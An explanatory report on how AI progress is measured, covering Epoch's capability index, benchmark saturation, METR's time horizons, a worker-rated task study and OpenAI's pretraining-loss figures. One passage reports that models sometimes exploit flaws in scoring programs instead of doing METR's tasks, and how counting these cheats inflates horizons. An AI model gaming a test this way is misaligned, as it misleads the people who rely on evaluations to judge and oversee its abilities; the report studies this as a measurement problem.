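The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well, so the test is much better evidence that progress sped up than for any particular form of future growth.

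WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's unusual conditions may be the reason. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, which isn't what developers have recently trained for. Also, only about a year of results came from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

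Reasoning models differ from other models in several ways that were introduced within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. Part of the acceleration therefore comes from models using more compute on each question. Users who pay for the extra compute do get better answers, but this is a different kind of gain from a model giving better answers with the same compute.

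The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a verifier can check answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. The evidence therefore best supports the third premise for problems with checkable answers, and is much weaker for a general acceleration.

### How long hard benchmarks last

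People also judge the pace by how quickly models master tests designed to be difficult. FrontierMath Tier 4 has research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many subjects. ARC-AGI-2 uses abstract puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve.

| Benchmark | Launch | Earlier best score | Best score, September 2026 | Status |
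|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% at launch | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, corrected problems) | Saturated after 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 54.2% in December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 95% (GPT-6 Astra) | Nearly saturated after 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% at launch (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra) | Disputed after six months |
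| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 41.0% in December 2025 (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 65%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.1) | Still in use after 20 months |

The December 2025 scores come from *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). Buntz warns that they are the developers' own figures. The September scores for ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam come from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. The launch scores for FrontierMath come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and those for ARC-AGI come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. QbitAI also reported that Epoch, which runs FrontierMath, had declared its Tier 4 saturated.

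Most of the rise in FrontierMath Tier 4 scores took place in a few months. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and Fable 5 reached 88% that June.

A short lifetime doesn't necessarily mean that progress is fast, because it also depends on the slope of the benchmark. Under the logistic formula, the time a test takes to go from 5% to 95% is

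lifetime in years = 5.9 / (slope × capability units gained per year).

At 0.55 units a year, a benchmark with a slope of 4 would last about 2.7 years, and one with a slope of 10 about 1.1 years. If newer benchmarks have questions that are closer together in difficulty, they will saturate sooner even at a constant rate of progress.

Developers drop saturated tests and move to new ones. TheZvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists the launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of the four tests is among them. OpenAI instead showed results on Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science and several others. So a long series depends on a method like the ECI to connect old tests with new ones.

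### Is a point always worth the same?

Epoch's choice of numbers for its two fixed models is arbitrary but harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A more serious problem is that the spacing between models depends on the method's assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve could give nearly the same ranking but make some gaps larger and others smaller.

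Claims about acceleration are especially sensitive to whether a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. The best models scored about 128 points in April 2024. If each point above that level represented half as much improvement as a point below it, the rise from 8 to 15 points a year would not reflect faster improvement.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. This is good evidence that the ECI measures something beyond its own set of tests. It doesn't establish that each point on the ECI represents the same gain in capability, since both scales could be distorted in the same way. The ECI is therefore more reliable for ranking models and telling whether the frontier is still advancing than for comparing the rate of progress in two periods.

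### Which benchmarks enter the index

Benchmark authors have little reason to write tests that no model will pass for decades, and developers train for the skills that popular tests measure. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, were both released in 2024, the year reasoning models appeared. If an index adds math and coding tests just as models improve at both, it could show an acceleration that would not appear on other tasks.

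Ho and colleagues accept that their choice of benchmarks probably favours mathematics and reasoning. The weighting is also partly arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Models also have different strengths, which a single score can't represent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Adding more programming tests would therefore tend to raise the scores of Claude models, and adding more image tests would tend to raise those of Gemini models.

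Epoch's use of several measures only partly answers the objection, because the three that show acceleration share the same emphasis. Progress didn't accelerate on the one measure built on unusual conditions. That is a reason to take the objection seriously, but a single benchmark with little early data can't settle it.

### Leaked and faulty questions

Leaked questions from one benchmark have a limited effect on a combined index's estimate of a model's ability, because the estimate also depends on the model's results on other benchmarks. Leaks across many benchmarks would inflate the estimate more.

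Vellum, an AI software company, cites Epoch's notice that OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. This is a good reason to be cautious about OpenAI's score of 97.6%. But it can't explain the general rise in scores, because Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88% in Epoch's own tests without that access, 13 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Faulty questions usually hold scores down. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch later rated the benchmark "Flawed".

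Those percentages imply about 82 defective problems out of 500. If no correct solution could pass them, a model without leaked knowledge would reach at most about 84%. In December 2025 the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 76% and 81%, according to Buntz. Their slow progress after that may have been due more to the test than to the models. Anyone who fits a curve with an assumed maximum of 100% would mistake such a stall for a lack of capability.

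FrontierMath had errors too. In June 2026 Epoch addressed faults in 42% of all its problems, leaving 43 of the original 50 in Tier 4, so the scores of 5% at launch and 97.6% in September come from somewhat different tests. But even if faults had made 42% of Tier 4 impossible to get right, a perfect model could still have scored 58% at launch, so they account for little of the increase.

### The same model with two scores

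Test conditions can change a result more than a new model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and calls the benchmark saturated. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that figure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) for a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. On the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model scored 62.7%.

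The best earlier score was 30.2%, by Claude Opus 5 in July. On the logistic scale, the step from 30.2% to 99.9% is almost six times as large as the step from 30.2% to 62.7%, so most of the apparent gain depends on the choice of harness.

OpenAI could fairly reply that a better harness is a real improvement to the product, because customers use the model and harness together. But a rate of progress has to compare scores measured under the same conditions. With the standard harness at both ends, the best score still doubled in six weeks.

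The ECI only partly meets this standard. Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but Ho and colleagues also used results from outside sources, which generally don't use the same harness for every model. Better harnesses may account for some of the index's rise.

A model's score also depends on how much reasoning it is allowed to do. TheZvi notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals one setting lower.

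When a safety filter stops Fable 5 from answering, the older Opus 4.8 can answer in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. The Decoder reports a share of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis counted these answers towards Fable 5's result, so Fable 5's score of 53.3% on that exam includes answers from Opus 4.8.

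## Measuring progress by the length of tasks models complete

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. Hours of human work are easier to interpret than index points, which mean little outside their index, but the result still depends on which tasks METR chooses and which people it times.

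### From timed people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and those in the first version took people between one second and 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four-step procedure.

1. METR pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
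2. It connects the model to a harness and lets it attempt each task six times.
3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It finds the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

The curve is

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The function σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

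For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58. The resulting curve predicts that Opus 4.5 succeeds in 63% of attempts at a two-hour task, 43% at an eight-hour task and 28% at a 24-hour task.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer, new to the project, could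 do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

### The series since GPT-4

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026, limited access | At least 16 hours |
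| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Most of these figures appear in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The Opus 4.5 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026.

The newest value came after METR changed its tasks. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the least certain in the table because it comes from a news article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information.

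### Three doubling times

METR summarises the trend as a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/T) in a year. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it estimated T for three periods. The last row gives the rate that Faisal reports from the November update.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times |
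| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The estimate of annual growth varies almost fivefold depending on the starting year. Later starting years give faster growth because the horizon, like the ECI, began to rise more quickly around 2024, but they also leave fewer models to fit. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the larger set of tasks, so a single unusual result can noticeably change the 89-day figure.

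Progress since GPT-5 provides a rough check on these rates. GPT-5's three-hour task length would have grown to about 64 hours by September 2026 at 89 days per doubling, and to about 24 hours at 131 days. GPT-6 Astra's task length of a working week, taken as 40 hours, falls between the two, though METR measured the two models on different tasks. The evidence therefore supports a range of seven to seventeen times a year better than any single figure within it.

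### Few long tasks, wide intervals

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The best models of early 2026 could do some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show where those models would start to fail. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used.

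The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 11 to 16 months of progress at the two faster rates. Lee reports that David Rein, who works at METR, has stressed how noisy such estimates are. Cotra adds that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. METR has little alternative, because timing several people on a week-long task is slow and expensive.

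Small decisions in the analysis also matter more near the limit. PulseAugur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling assumptions and limitations* quotes METR as saying that a correction to its curve-fitting lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. At the faster rates, this equals four to six weeks of progress.

Cheating can make a much larger difference. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and people then review them and decide the final score. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a task, with two honest successes, two cheats and two failures. Its success rate is 33% if cheats count as failures, 50% if METR leaves them out and 67% if they count as successes. Going from 33% to 67% raises the odds of success fourfold. If that happened on every task, and the model's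 success curve were as flat as Opus 4.5's, its time horizon would be eleven times longer when cheats counted as successes than when they counted as failures. In June 2026 METR reported separate values for GPT-5.6 Sol under three ways of scoring cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

### Artificial tasks and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too contrived to show how soon AI could replace knowledge workers. A program can score every task, and none involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake.

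METR listed these differences itself. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their success drops substantially when scoring covers the whole result rather than only what an automatic test can check. METR defends its method mainly by pointing to the trend. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similarly exponential trends but very different horizons. METR warns that the data for many of these areas are weaker.

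The November update tests judgment more directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. These results support Witkin's view that a week-long horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence that a model can do a week of open-ended research.

Developers' internal data show a similar trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's curve to the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months,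 though it remained far below a working week. Researchers probably gave agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the gain.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares 80% horizons instead. He puts them at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long people take to do it, and a specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. Even a tenfold correction would leave the extrapolated estimates three to four times as long as his, so the difference in tasks must matter too.

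Witkin also objects that the human times rest on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's description of the people it hires answers only part of this objection, because their experience doesn't make the sample any larger. The effect on the measured pace depends on whether the error varies with task length. If every human time were double the true time, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. If the times were right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 16-hour tasks, a measured rise from one hour to 16 would really be a rise from one hour to eight. That is three doublings instead of four, so a measured doubling time of three months should have been four. Guessing the times for the longest tasks makes this second kind of error more likely.

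### Half the attempts fail

A model that fails at a task half the time is of limited use. After the Mythos Preview result, Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart with a 50% threshold does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. He also denied that Mythos had "broken" the chart, since METR's tasks would still have plenty of room to measure improvement at a threshold of 80% or 95%.

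METR answers that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. The formula explains when that should be true. The 80% horizon is

h₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β),

so it stays a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon as long as β doesn't change. If β falls, the 50% horizon can grow while the 80% horizon stands still. Opus 4.5 showed signs of this. Its 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. By spring 2026 Mythos Preview had reached about four hours at 80%, according to Naam, so the stall didn't last.

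METR declines to report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. Extrapolating the curve above gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Most of the data lies far from that point, but the estimate shows that a 50% horizon of nearly five hours is little help in judging whether a model can do work that must almost never fail.

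Marcus is therefore right about reliability, and his point about the remaining room also helps with measurement. An 80% horizon of four hours is well within the range of METR's tasks, so METR could still track the 80% trend when it could no longer locate the 50% point. His objection is weaker against the measured pace, because a fixed threshold can show improvement wherever it is set.

### Exponential growth or levelling off

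METR fits an exponential curve, which has no upper limit. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's results for 15 leading models up to November 2025 to argue that curves which level off are similarly plausible. Their simplest alternative is a single S-curve,

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The other symbols set when the curve rises and how steeply. In their fit, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed afterwards.

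Their second model separates the base model from its reasoning ability:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)),

b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂), r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂).

Here b is the base model's contribution and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. The two multiply because reasoning adds more to a stronger base model. If b levels off just as r begins to rise, their product can look like one continuous exponential. Ge and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a series of staggered S-curves produces growth that is exponential at first, gradually slows, and stops once the last curve levels off. Continued growth then requires a new breakthrough each time the gains from an old one run out.

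The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levelled off after that.

The S-curves fitted the existing data better, with a mean squared error of 27 for the single S-curve and 204 for the two-part model, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to the horizon itself. Without the logarithm, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon is four minutes, as for GPT-5, whose horizon is hours, so the last few models dominate the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and describe their curves as a plausible alternative to METR's.

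Later models give a better test of the single S-curve. An S-curve is at half its ceiling when growth is fastest. The single S-curve puts that point in June 2025, when the best horizon was about two hours, so it implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 49 minutes when the paper appeared in February 2026, though it was not among the paper's 15 models. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval is above four hours.

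The two-part model did better, but its forecast was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's first measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR's original seven-month doubling time gives about seven hours in early July 2026. The two-part model gave a similar figure for that date, but METR had already estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. If the estimates of a working-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra and a 3.6-month doubling time are right, growth also continued after the predicted slowdown.

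These results count against the two fitted curves but don't settle whether the idea behind them is right. Epoch's finding that reasoning models follow a separate, steeper trend fits the division into two parts. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously, as METR points out. The horizon data show no slowdown up to late 2026, but we can't tell from them whether the next breakthrough will arrive in time.

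### Ordinary work, judged by workers

METR's trend would be more convincing if people outside METR found similar progress on different tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, 2026) tested 41 language models on tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They had GPT-4 select tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They wrote 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and had five of the models answer each example.

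People with experience in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, and a score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. In more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers reached that level. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

The researchers fitted a curve much like METR's, with an added term for the model's release date:

P(score of 7 or more) = σ(α + δR + β × log₁₀ T),

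where T is the human time and R is the release date. Across all models, without the date term, β was −0.27. A task ten times as long therefore had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. METR's data give a slope of −1.08 by the same method, four times as steep. The difference isn't simply that METR tests software, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was also shallow, at −0.29. Mertens and colleagues suggest that METR's tasks are more deterministic. Finding a particular bug either works or doesn't, while a written answer can be acceptable without being perfect.

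Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Failure rates fell by 22% to 27% a year, depending on task length, a pace that would halve them every 2.19 to 2.76 years. Short and long tasks improved similarly, which the researchers liken to a rising tide. This is independent evidence of steady progress on work that no automatic verifier can score.

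Progress looks much faster when the same data are expressed as METR does. The task length that models could handle at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figure of 3.6 months. But success falls so slowly with task length that doubling the length lowers it by only about two percentage points, so a model that gains two points appears to handle tasks twice as long. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to use the change in success rates.

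The two measures give different results for which quality of answer is improving faster. For answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time for task length was 1.6 months, and the researchers describe progress at this level as faster. But the failure rate for these answers took 3.16 to 4.51 years to halve, longer than for acceptable answers. Comparing doubling times from different studies therefore requires comparing the slopes of the curves as well.

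The study probably overstates how much of a real job the models could do. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models didn't have to edit files, use other software or consult colleagues. A 700-word limit may have hurt some long answers, although 84% were under 600 words. The trend covers little more than a year and ends before the agents of 2026, so it can't confirm the most recent gains METR measured.

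## What pretraining loss shows about the pace

Benchmark scores and time horizons depend on post-training, the harness and how much reasoning the tester allows. Pretraining loss depends on none of these, because it is calculated directly from the probabilities a pretrained model assigns to a text. Developers rarely publish it, since it shows competitors how well their pretraining is going. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026 to support a proposal for industry-wide limits based partly on loss, and Anthropic replied with its own in December.

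### From probabilities to perplexity

The log-perplexity of a model on a test text is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after seeing the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so L is 1.03. Raising the last probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers L to 0.80, while raising the first from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 lowers it only to 1.00. Most of the room for improvement is therefore in the tokens that surprise the model.

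*Perplexity* is e^L. A log-perplexity of 0.91 gives a perplexity of 2.48, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among about two and a half tokens. A log-perplexity of 0.76 gives 2.14. As log-perplexity falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rises from 40% to 47%.

Loss also measures compression, because a model that predicts a text better can store it in less space. At a loss of L, it needs L / ln 2 bits per token. That is 1.31 bits at a loss of 0.91 and 1.10 bits at 0.76, a saving of about 16%.

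PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who point out that a low perplexity score, which means a model predicts text well, doesn't prove accuracy. If people often make a certain mistake in writing, a model that predicts their writing well will predict the mistake too.

### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* dates to 22 November. They cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as an internal model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, held out of training. Private code is a reasonable choice because it is much less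 likely than public web pages to end up in a training corpus by accident.

The table's values for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" proposal.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and o1 (December 2024) | About 0.904 | 2.47 |
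| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| A later model that solved open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 |

Pachocki links these loss values to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of written reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Below 0.8, he writes, "transformative capabilities" emerged in cybersecurity and mathematics. He says nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which value. The abilities were therefore matched to the curve after the fact, and the curve can't be used to reliably predict which abilities a future loss will bring.

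The mathematics example is the most informative of these because the task stayed roughly the same while the model changed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began after it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. But a new model usually gets new post-training as well, so the example can't isolate the effect of lower loss.

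### A sevenfold change of slope

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two straight lines that meet at a break. The first falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026. The second falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second. METR showed OpenAI's internal model on the chart but left it out of the fit.

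The slow line averages over an uneven history. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3, two years later. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), another post by TheZvi, notes that even GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had barely better pretraining than GPT-4. So before the break, OpenAI's typical model improved sharply once and then hardly at all for almost three years, rather than by a steady 0.022 a year.

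Some of the flatness probably comes from counting the same pretrained model more than once. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as they would if OpenAI built o1 by giving GPT-4o's base model more post-training. In that case, the thirteen releases came from fewer than thirteen pretraining runs, and the repeats make the first line flatter.

GPT-4.5 was the large exception in this period, with a loss of 0.876, well below that of models released around the same time. Don't Worry About the Vase puts GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at about the same level. If only record-setting models count, as they did for release dates and benchmark scores, loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the model at 0.76, loss then fell by about 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a fourfold acceleration instead of a sevenfold one.

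Pretraining at OpenAI improved much faster in 2026 than before. How much faster is less certain, because the faster trend covers only about nine months of releases and the comparison depends heavily on one unusually large older model.

### Delayed scale-up or faster research

Free Press Journal describes a footnote in which OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. OpenAI also says there that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Its main argument for limits is that AI may soon speed up pretraining research dramatically, perhaps from 2027. Crediting automation with most of the 2026 acceleration would have supported that argument, so OpenAI's more modest account is fairly credible.

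gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version of the same explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size on computers it already had.

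A delay alone could produce the bend. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by 0.06, and that a developer's hardware and methods improve enough for one such increase every 18 months. If the developer uses each improvement immediately, loss falls by 0.04 a year. If technical problems instead block every large run for three years, the developer has two tenfold increases still to make. It then makes both within nine months, and loss falls by 0.12, a rate of 0.16 a year. The chart shows loss falling four times as fast, although hardware and methods improved at the same pace throughout.

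If this explanation is right, the long-run average is a better guide to the pace than the slope since February. The average fall from GPT-4 to a loss of 0.76 in November 2026 is about 0.04 a year. Pachocki expects further new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at METR's recent rate but about a year and a half at the average rate.

gw presents the delay as the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. It fits the timing well, and OpenAI's own account points the same way. But it relies on outside guesses about when each model was trained and which releases share a base, and it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from AI-assisted research.

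Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of date, which would test part of the explanation. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI just used more compute. If their loss is lower than the old curve predicts for their compute, better methods or better data contributed too. Distinguishing human research from automated research would require other evidence, such as a record of which design changes came from AI systems and how much each one lowered the loss.

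### Doubts about the measurement

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the held-out dataset is small, which OpenAI admits. This makes tiny differences unreliable, such as the 0.002 between o1 and o3, but it is a weaker objection to the fall in 2026, which was more than fifty times as large. Every model was also tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or difficult passage affected all of them. The differences between models are therefore less noisy than the individual values.

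A more specific problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, from cl100k to o200k with GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it changes when the number of tokens does. If o200k cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries about 5% more of the total prediction error, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. The switch would then have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

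It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it didn't, the early line is too flat. In the 5% example, the correction would raise GPT-3.5's value by about 0.05, which would add roughly 0.016 a year to the early slope over the three years before the break. The later slope would then be about four times as steep as the early one, not seven times. So the tokenizer could explain part of the difference between the slopes, but it can't have caused the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Willison (2026), a software developer who maintains a token-counting tool, refers to a single default tokenizer for GPT-5 and GPT-6, which suggests that OpenAI didn't. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

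The test text is also all code. A model can get better at predicting code because it has become better generally, or because its developer put more code into the training mix. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose not to compare models by their loss on a fixed text. They were training models on different datasets, and a model has an advantage on any text that resembles its training data. Raschka lists the share of code in the mix among the things developers still adjust to improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models' loss on code would have fallen faster than their loss on other text.

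The best reply is that the improvement wasn't confined to code. OpenAI's models also made striking progress in mathematics in the same period, and Raschka finds that loss still tracks perceived real-world performance surprisingly well. But mathematics and programming have much in common, and reinforcement learning improves both, so separate loss curves for prose, mathematics and code would be far more convincing. OpenAI could calculate them with little compute from models it already has.

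Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the graph's whole shape is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports his concern and doubts it, but accepts that he could be right. The tokenizer and the training mix could each create an artefact. Neither effect seems large enough to produce the entire bend, but together they could make it look considerably sharper than it was.

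#### How much is a fall in loss worth?

No model can reach a loss of zero, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several reasonable lines a programmer will write next. According to Mint's *Explained*, OpenAI lists as a limitation that it doesn't know the lowest possible loss. Without that number, we can't tell how much of the avoidable loss a given improvement removes. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about a quarter of it if the minimum is 0.3, but almost half if the minimum is 0.6.

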